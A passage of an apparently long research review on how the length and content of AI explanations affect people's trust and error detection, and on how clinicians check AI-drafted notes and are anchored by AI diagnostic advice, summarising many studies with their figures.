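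Both gaps narrowed for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same ratings, which overstates the improvement. For GPT-3.5, though, the average result across all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with ordinary explanations.

Participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They could tell from the wording which answers to doubt, but they did not know enough to find better ones. In a hospital, someone who doubts a statement can open the chart or ask a colleague, so the same warning might help more there.

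### Whether longer answers are more often right

In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found almost no link between the length of LLMs' answers to radiology questions and their correctness, so a longer answer gave little reason for more trust. They gave 169 multiple-choice questions to 34 LLMs. The median correct answer was 280 tokens long, and the median incorrect answer was 256.

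The difference in length between correct and incorrect answers was probably not due to chance, but it is too small to help readers tell them apart. If you picked one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the correct one would be longer about 52% of the time. This is a discrimination score of 0.52, lower than that of the readers in the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

The LLMs then answered the same questions with the help of a report that another system had compiled from a radiology reference collection. Their answers became more than twice as long, and their average accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. But the median correct answer had 660 tokens and the median incorrect answer had 668, so length still did not indicate which answers were right. The added evidence probably explains the improvement. The comparison covered models with very different writing styles, so it may hide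 a link between length and accuracy within a single model.

A longer answer can be a sign that the model was given misleading information. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), an LLM set to reason step by step wrote its shortest responses when it had helpful background information and its longest when that information was misleading. The researchers suggest that it wrote more because it was trying to reconcile conflicting information. A reader who took length as a sign of thoroughness would be most impressed by the responses written from misleading information.

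### Spotting wrong answers at three lengths

An overconfident reader may still notice a clear mistake. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested error detection directly in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They recruited 24 professionals from fields including finance, healthcare and logistics. Each judged 15 answers by GPT-5 to questions from a critical-thinking test, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Every answer gave its reasoning and ended with yes or no.

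Eight of the 15 answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers put an error in the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length. The table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Length of AI answer | Participants rejected a wrong answer | Participants accepted a right answer |
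|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Participants who read short answers accepted about 75% of the wrong ones and 72% of the right ones, so they showed no sign that they could tell the two apart. Participants did best with medium-length answers, accepting 81% of the right ones but still 46% of the wrong ones.

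Friedman and colleagues describe medium length as a potential "sweet spot", but the evidence for this is weak. The intervals overlap, and the true detection rate could plausibly be about 40% at every length. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the analysis accounted for differences in question difficulty but not in participants' skill.

A bigger problem is that each question had only one AI answer, written at one length. The seven wrong answers were split among three lengths, an average of just over two per length. If the two or three medium ones happened to contain the most obvious contradictions, medium answers would look safer even if length had no effect. Statistical adjustment for difficulty can't rule this out with so few questions. To separate the effect of length from that of the question, researchers would have to show different people short, medium and long answers to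 the same question, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

The planted errors were also unusual because a careful reader could find them without knowing anything else about the subject, by noticing that the conclusion did not follow from the reasoning. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". An AI summary that gives the wrong date for a scan may be internally consistent, and a reader could find that error only by checking the record. The results therefore provide little evidence about errors of fact.

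The study also didn't test text that most workplaces would call long. Its longest answer had 150 words, less than a quarter of the length of the median outpatient note in Oregon in 2018. It therefore can't show whether error detection would keep falling or level off as answers grow to 600 words.

### When more explanation made no difference

A much larger experiment found no difference between brief and extensive explanations. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. They decided whether to hire each candidate, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final decision. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one argument for the recommendation, and another saw three. In the paper's example, the single argument is about 60 words long and the three together are about 175.

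Halfway through, participants began to see a rating of each candidate's personality. The researchers told them that the AI system did not have this rating. After that, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI recommendation in 77.3% of cases. Agreement was 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning, so nearly all of the increase came from showing any reasoning at all.

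That extra agreement reduced the benefit of the personality rating, which raised participants' accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Clinicians also often have information the software lacks, because they have examined the patient. If they respond as these participants did, cutting the AI system's reasoning by two-thirds would not help them make better use of that information. Chen and colleagues caution that experts might respond differently.

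Other results on length are mixed. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, centre or right before and after seeing an AI label. The odds of changing their decision were about three times as high for people who saw a three-point explanation as for those who saw a one-sentence explanation. But the AI label differed between the groups for 8 of the 60 articles. Political leaning also has no clear right answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake.

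In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how much users' confidence changed. However, answers in the main versions differed in length by only about 21 words, which may have been too little to reveal an effect.

### Explanations that raise confidence but not accuracy

If the presence of an explanation matters more than its length, an irrelevant explanation might be as persuasive as a relevant one. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), using forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. A statistical model made the forecasts, and two LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, explained them in up to 200 words. In an earlier study, explanations produced this way had scored more than 4 out of 5 for quality.

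No people took part in the new tests. The same two LLMs played the part of the readers and made all 2,730 judgments. In one test they estimated how far off each forecast was, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5:

| What the LLM judges saw | Correct judgments | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Data and the right explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Data and an explanation of a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

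The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose slightly with the right explanation and nearly as much with the irrelevant one, although the second increase was of borderline statistical significance. In a similar test, though, adding an explanation to the full data did not clearly raise confidence.

The researchers found a larger effect when they falsified the past consumption figures, making them too low for winter weeks and too high for summer ones. The judges flagged 30% of the bad forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, and 15% when they saw one. The LLM that wrote the explanations had described the false figures as though they made sense. This could matter wherever one LLM checks another's work, but we can't assume that a control-room operator would miss the same proportion.

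Some experiments suggest that adding an explanation to an AI answer can increase people's confidence or reliance without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose over these stages. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased reliance on AI predictions without improving average accuracy, and that persuasive ones caused large changes in decision time. However, explanations did not affect confidence in the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026).

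### Why longer text might persuade or help

People may take length as a sign of effort or knowledge, which would explain why readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues became more confident without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also cite a study of peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even when the information was the same. But length alone does not seem to increase trust, since Chen and colleagues did not find more agreement with 175 words than with 60.

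Shallow reading could explain the lack of difference, since someone who skims an explanation for the verdict will respond in much the same way to one argument or three. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's verdict were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning, and still said they trusted it. Friedman and colleagues also saw participants defer to the AI's conclusion instead of examining the steps behind it.

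Steyvers and colleagues propose that shallow reading can also lead people to trust longer explanations, because a person who skims needs something easy to judge by. Researchers could test this by recording how long people spend on each part of an explanation, but Friedman and colleagues did not measure reading time.

Extra text can also help readers catch errors by giving them more to check. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants said that inconsistencies in ChatGPT's answers affected how much they relied on them. A bare yes or no can't contain such inconsistencies, which might be why participants in the study by Friedman and colleagues caught more errors in medium answers than in short ones, if that difference is real. The drop for long answers would need another explanation, such as fatigue or skimming.

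What the extra text contains seems to matter. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the AI answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw different text beside the answers:

| Text shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
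|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they read arguments in favour of them. When they also read arguments against, they had a reason to reject an answer, and they accepted fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. The full reasoning was longer than the summary, but it mainly increased acceptance of right answers. The groups were small, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the table does not support the idea that adding text always makes readers worse at judging an answer.

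### Why shorter text is not always safer

Removing an explanation can reduce confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the nine-word statements lowered readers' confidence in both but did not clearly help them tell the two apart. Lower confidence would help readers who trust a system too much, but it could harm those who already reject good advice, as the British general practitioners in Goddard's experiment sometimes did.

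Shortening an answer may also remove what a reader needs to understand it. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), an analysis of conversations between students and an AI tutor, found that each extra 100 words in the tutor's answer was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next message. But at any given length, students showed more understanding when the answer included concrete elaboration. The study was observational, and the tutor may have written more for students who were already confused.

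*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found that, in real conversations about finance, the effect of an answer's length also depended on how densely it packed information. Users were less likely to ask for clarification after longer answers when density was low, but more likely to when it was high. These are also correlations, and a user who asks for clarification has at least noticed a problem. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, squeezing the same claims into fewer words could make an AI summary harder to follow.

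## What people miss when they check an AI draft

Participants in the experiments on answer length usually had to accept or reject a single answer. Checking a draft is harder. A physician who signs a discharge note is responsible for every statement in it and for anything important it leaves out, so they have to find and fix each mistake.

### How checking differs from writing

A physician who writes a note from scratch starts with what they know about the patient and decides what the next reader needs. With an AI draft, the physician has to compare each finished sentence with the record or with memory. A draft with 12 statements needs at most 12 comparisons. But to notice a missing fact, the physician has to think of everything the note should contain and look for each item, which is much of the work of writing the note.

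*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of AI tools for clinical records and describes the clinician's role as changing from "author to editor". It suggests that a fluent note containing a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough one.

Some errors are odd enough that anyone would notice them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a Dutch AI scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. The cardiologists who reported these errors also once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had talked about their cancer history. That line reads like ordinary medical advice, so a tired reader could easily mistake it for the cancer specialist's plan.

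Reviewers may also disagree about what is missing. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians examined 250 facts that software had flagged as possible omissions from 25 AI summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only 71 of those, about half. Hospital staff who are asked to check drafts for completeness may therefore apply different standards.

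*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published figures on how often people notice missing information. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which the paper treats as an optimistic upper bound. In a study by Shen and colleagues, twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, averaging 61.8%. Missing words are easier to catch than missing facts because readers can detect them from the surrounding text. A draft that leaves out a whole fact, such as an allergy, can still read well.

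### Planted errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues tested physicians' checking directly in a simulation published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

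- a typing error in the name of a medication
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can be fatal, as a stomach bug.

In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only five flagged the child's condition. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without edits. One physician corrected all four.

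Some physicians read enough of a faulty draft to want to improve it, but left the dangerous error in. If at least 13 missed each error and no more than nine sent the draft unedited, at least four must have changed something else in each faulty draft.

According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Omissions are therefore not always harder to notice than errors. In this experiment, physicians could catch both missed emergencies by using the patient's message, but a reader checking vaccination advice had to know the current guidance or look it up.

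After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. In a real inbox, the share of faulty drafts is probably well below four in 18, which would leave fewer errors to miss but could, by the same reasoning, make reviewers less alert. If one draft in 50 were faulty and reviewers still missed two-thirds of those, about 13 of every 1,000 replies would reach patients with an error.

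The experiment had no group of physicians who wrote replies without drafts, so we don't know how many would have recognised the child's condition on their own, or how many of the misses the drafts caused. Four errors are also too few to establish which kinds are hardest to spot.

### Errors that survived review in an emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a randomised trial, published in October 2026, that measured the review of AI drafts during real care in a paediatric emergency department. Researchers assigned 153 children to receive either discharge documents that staff assembled from standard templates or ones that began as LLM drafts. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with LLM drafts.

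Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. The researchers looked at two kinds of error in the drafts: unsupported additions and wrongly expanded abbreviations. For example, a draft might say "multiple sclerosis" where the record used "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

The *residual error rate* is the share of AI errors that are still in the text after a person has reviewed it:

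Residual error rate = errors left after review ÷ errors in the draft

| Type of error | In the drafts | Corrected | Left after review | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| Wrong expansions | 22 | 6 | 16 | 73% |
| Both types | 44 | 24 | 20 | 45% |

Clinicians left wrong expansions in the draft four times as often as unsupported additions. With only 22 errors of each type, the true rates are uncertain. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 39% for additions and 52% to 87% for expansions. These don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but errors in the same document or reviewed by the same clinician may not be independent.

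The combined rate of 45% applies only to an equal mix of the two error types. If the same clinicians corrected each type at the same rate in drafts with 40 additions and four wrong expansions, about 10 of the 44 errors would remain, or 23%. With four additions and 40 wrong expansions, about 30 would remain, or 68%. A hospital therefore can't assume that one product's residual error rate will apply to another.

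An invented treatment may be easier to catch than a wrongly expanded abbreviation because it conflicts with the clinician's memory of the visit. The wrong expansion corresponds to something in the record, so the clinician sees a familiar item in the expected place and may not read the full phrase closely. If so, the simplest remedy would be to leave ambiguous abbreviations as the clinician wrote them, but the trial did not test this.

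Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final physician records as seriously consequential, in either group. This is reassuring, but when none appear in 58 documents, the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%. The finding also covers only the records meant for physicians. Families understood their child's care about equally well in both groups, and the trial did not track the children's longer-term health.

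### Why a count of edits does not measure safety

Hospitals can easily record how many drafts clinicians change or how many words they alter, but these counts don't measure how many errors clinicians correct. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 48 drafts (83%) but made only 24 corrections to the two types of error, so at least half of the edited drafts had only other changes, such as improved wording or added facts.

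The number of words a clinician changes in an AI draft is a poor measure of how carefully they checked it. One clinician might rewrite 40 words for style but miss a dose that is ten times too high, while another corrects only the dose. Counting changed words would make the first look 40 times as thorough. A low count is just as hard to interpret, because a clinician may leave a draft unchanged after checking it carefully or without reading it.

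Editing habits also vary widely. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed the everyday and clinical terms in AI scribe drafts. Most (175) made moderate changes, 28 made much larger ones, and four accepted their drafts almost exactly as written. The analysis could not establish whether those four had better drafts, simpler cases or less interest in checking.

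Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, looked at what the changes were about. They took 200 notes that clinicians had edited, from 33 specialties at one California health system, and divided the edits into 713 units, some of which covered several subjects. Most concerned clinical content:

| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
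|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

These figures show that clinicians change content as well as wording. In one example from the paper, "one pump" of an epilepsy drug was replaced with a dose of 500 mg. But the researchers counted only the changes clinicians made, so the figures leave out any errors they missed. Few edits involved abbreviations, which could mean that the scribes handled them well or that clinicians overlooked most of the mistakes, as they did in the paediatric trial. To find out which, someone has to compare the draft and the signed note with the source.

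### When editing made notes less complete

Editing can also remove useful information from a draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a test with six emergency physicians in Seoul. They wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, took an hour's break and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was produced.

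| Quality | Physician's own note | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited by physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes were more concise than the drafts but less complete and slightly less correct. The physicians apparently cut some material that the raters valued. Even so, the edited notes scored higher on all four measures than the ones the physicians had written themselves.

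The drop in correctness was only 0.07 points, and the raters agreed poorly on correctness. They also saw each AI draft six times, once for each physician, and may have come to recognise it. When the researchers kept only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise, but their other differences from the drafts were no longer statistically clear. The study is therefore weak evidence that editing made notes less accurate, but it also gives no sign that editing made them more accurate, which is the usual reason for requiring it.

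The physicians mostly kept the AI's wording. Their edited notes scored 0.83 for similarity to the draft (1 means identical text) and 0.69 for similarity to the notes they had written an hour earlier. Only one of the six physicians stayed closer to their own version. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32, although the second session would have been faster anyway because they had already worked through the cases once.

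The researchers also audited the 50 drafts for errors. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this, and the least experienced left it in. One error and six physicians are too few to draw conclusions about experience, but the result fits the paediatric trial, in which clinicians removed most of the invented content.

Six drafts were missing facts. The researchers looked for the same facts in the physicians' own notes and found them missing from 21 of the 36. They took this as a sign that the missing facts were minor, which may be true. But a physician who would not think to include a fact is also unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it. The comparison used notes the physicians wrote themselves, so it does not show how many of the missing facts they restored when editing the drafts.

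AI drafts sometimes leave out important information. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* examined 20 AI summaries from a Dutch hospital that had scored poorly for completeness. Ten did not properly describe the course of the patient's illness, and nine lacked the management plan.

### Checking notes from AI scribes

When an AI scribe drafts a note, the clinician who held the consultation is often the only person who can check it. Products differ in whether they keep the recording, and O'Kane and colleagues say NHS England's guidance recommends automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but once the recording and transcript are gone, a later reader can't check the note against what was said.

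In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Two AI models then tried to refute each suspected error, and 31.3% of the unreviewed notes contained at least one that survived. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Two products also recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

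The clinician who took the telephone call would know that no examination had happened, but would notice the mistake only by reading that part of the note. The signing clinician is therefore the best person to catch this kind of error and may be the last person who can.

The number of errors that clinicians miss depends partly on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues reviewed about a fifth of the notes again under different standards and found errors in 28% to 97% of them, depending on the standard. Under the most lenient reviewing instruction, 79.0% of suspected errors were accepted, compared with 9.3% under the strict one. Two hospitals using different standards could therefore report very different residual error rates for the same signed notes.

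Clinicians can report only the errors they notice in their drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. Fox and colleagues report that accidental omissions were the most common problem, occurring in 18% of the rated notes. That figure would not include any omissions the physicians overlooked when they reviewed the drafts.

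Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's study of 385 consultations, by Bergman and colleagues, in which an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes and clinicians without such help flagged errors in 6.2%. The vendor deliberately made the automated reviewer more sensitive, so part of the gap may be trivial errors or false alarms. The rest would be errors that the clinicians missed, but the two figures alone can't show how many.

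An AI reviewer does not clearly solve the problem of missing facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the best arrangements of AI models caught 24.6% to 36.9% of omissions in tests. This is close to the physicians' rate in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, although the tasks differed.

Guo and colleagues found in interviews that clinicians often dealt with these weaknesses by either editing heavily or using the scribe only for the sections they considered reliable. Using it for fewer sections leaves less to check but gives up part of the benefit.

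### When review improved the draft

Physicians' review clearly improved AI drafts in a small randomised trial in Kyoto. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) had 17 physicians in an eye department prepare discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote the documents themselves from templates. Specialists who did not know how each document had been produced scored it from 0 to 10.

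| How the document was produced | Discharge summary | Referral letter |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, unedited | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Physician alone | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| AI draft, edited by physician | 7.8 | 8.0 |

Editing raised the average score by 1.8 points for summaries and 2.7 for referrals. In the main analysis, edited referrals were clearly better than those physicians wrote alone, but the difference for summaries could be due to chance. Only one specialist rated each case, and the specialists often guessed correctly how a document had been produced, which could have influenced their scores.

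The Kyoto drafts had more room for improvement. They scored below the physicians' own documents, whereas the Seoul drafts scored above the physicians' own notes on everything except conciseness. Physicians in Kyoto also spent much longer on each document. By the trial's estimates, those with a draft took over six minutes per summary and about three and a half per referral, compared with about half a minute per note in Seoul. The documents and patients also differed, so we can't tell how much the extra time contributed.

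Takayama and colleagues found that AI drafts did not clearly save time overall. Summaries took about a minute less with a draft and referrals about a minute more, but both differences could be due to chance.

Review has also worked well for dictated notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Professional transcriptionists took part in that process, so it involved more than a physician glancing through the text before signing. The task was also probably easier than checking an AI scribe's draft. A physician who dictates a note has already chosen its content, so the reviewer mainly has to find words that the software misheard. An AI scribe also selects what to include, so its reviewer has to check that selection as well.

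All of these reviewers worked in healthcare, so their results may not apply to other workers, such as a control-room operator who signs an AI-drafted shift handover.

### Errors in documents that people write

A draft can contain errors after review and still be better than what a person would have written. Clinicians' own notes are far from perfect, as the copied errors in residents' intensive care notes showed. O'Kane and colleagues also cite nursing research in which 50.5% of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud were never recorded.

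Studies that directly compare AI notes with human notes have had different results. Fox and colleagues describe a study by Reddy and colleagues in which 30 raters compared notes from eleven AI scribes with notes from eighteen people and preferred the human notes on every measure of quality. They also cite a vendor's study by Palm and colleagues that found unsupported statements in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Raters answered a single yes-or-no question about each note, so the comparison does not distinguish a harmless embellishment from an invented diagnosis.

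People and AI systems also tend to make different errors. In one comparison that O'Kane and colleagues cite, AI summaries were less likely than clinicians' to leave information out, but more likely to contain irrelevant or invented material. If that holds more widely, a clinician's review could suit AI drafts quite well, because clinicians in the paediatric trial removed most of the invented material. The reviewed drafts in Seoul and Kyoto scored higher than documents that physicians wrote alone. But the clinicians in the paediatric trial left 16 wrongly expanded abbreviations in place, and a physician who wrote "MS" knowing what it meant would have been unlikely to make that mistake.

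## How written AI advice changes expert decisions

A clinician who does not read a draft closely can miss an error in it. Wrong advice can also do harm when an expert reads every word, because it can change how they think about the case. One way this happens is through *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to early information when making a judgement. An expert who suspects that an AI suggestion is wrong may still reach a conclusion closer to it than they would have reached without it.

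### How advice becomes an anchor

Suppose a 60-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain that began after dinner, and an LLM suggests acid reflux before the physician has formed a view. The physician starts to think of the pain as a stomach problem and asks about heartburn before breathlessness. When the pain eases after an antacid, the physician takes this as confirmation, although heart pain can also come and go. Having found a plausible explanation, the physician looks less hard for another and may not order the second blood test that would reveal a heart attack.

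Most experiments record only the advice and the final decision, so researchers usually have to infer the steps in between. There is some evidence that advice influences experts more when it comes early. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an LLM when they saw its explanation before making their own judgement. There is also some evidence that AI can make experts search less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, in the experiment with ten British breast-screening readers, the readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had failed to flag a cancer. They were responding to a missing prompt, not written advice, but the result fits an argument by Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information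 or think it through.

People also anchor on advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

LLMs can also anchor on clinicians' answers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 cases in which a clinician and an LLM both listed possible diagnoses. The LLM listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A physician who tells an LLM what they suspect before asking for its opinion could mistake a repetition of their own view for independent confirmation.

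When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far advice pulls it:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − own estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a pathologist thinks that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 0.5.

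Moving towards advice is often sensible. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that moving about halfway is generally rational when the advice is independent of one's own estimate, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. Moving towards advice becomes a mistake when people give it more weight than it deserves. Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure in the example is 20%, the pathologist's estimate has wrongly moved above that threshold, even though the pathologist never accepted the AI's number, and the test could miss a mutation that affects treatment.

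### Wrong advice and AI-trained physicians

Physicians can know that LLMs make mistakes and still not know which answer is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

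Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI.

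The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. Physicians named up to three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. They earned points for each part, so a physician could lose points for poor reasoning even with the right diagnosis. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

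| Measure | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

The averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If results on the other three were unaffected, physicians' reasoning scores fell by about 28 points on each case with flawed advice. Physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, several times as long as an emergency physician may get to review a record, so extreme haste can't explain the result.

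The comparison group received good advice, which may have raised its scores and widened the gap between the groups. The trial therefore can't show that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

The trial had no untrained group, so it also can't show how much the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. But wrong advice still affected the trained physicians, so a hospital should not rely on a similar course alone to protect against it.

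### Gains and losses in dermatology

Experts can benefit from AI advice overall and still adopt some of its mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured both effects in 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

Physicians first chose an answer to each question alone. They then saw the answer chosen by an AI system and the passages it had cited from guidelines or a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own. The AI wrote no argument for its choice, so physicians read only the source passages, with relevant sentences highlighted.

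| Physician's first answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 51% of their wrong answers and abandoned 4% of their right ones, making nearly five helpful changes for every harmful one. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

Average accuracy improved at every level of experience, from residents to physicians with ten or more years in practice. Chanda and colleagues did not break down the 23 losses by experience, so we don't know whether senior physicians were less likely to give up a right answer. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look at the question.

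Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The AI's answer was wrong in 17 of these cases and right in the other six. In those six, perhaps the cited passages confused the physicians, or they had second thoughts. The count of 23 therefore slightly overstates how often physicians followed bad advice in this study.

Physicians' opinions of the cited passages were closely linked to what they did next:

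| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a passage seemed to support the AI, physicians were more willing both to correct a mistake and to abandon a right answer. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the AI's answer is correct. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not control how supportive the passages were. Physicians who already found the AI's answer plausible may have been more inclined to see the passage as supporting it, so the table does not prove that the passages changed anyone's mind.

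These physicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, so it could not have framed their first reading of the question. They still abandoned 17 correct answers after seeing wrong advice, which shows that experts can be misled even after reaching the right conclusion by themselves.

The balance of benefit and harm varies between trials. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI suggestions included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those without. Clinicians who had the suggestions rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. The AI alone scored 77.1%, so they may have lost more by rejecting good suggestions than by accepting bad ones.

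Sánchez describes an earlier trial of 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. All the physicians could use conventional medical resources. The unassisted group in the nephrology trial had none, which may partly explain why the AI seemed more helpful in that trial.

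### When the advice is a single category

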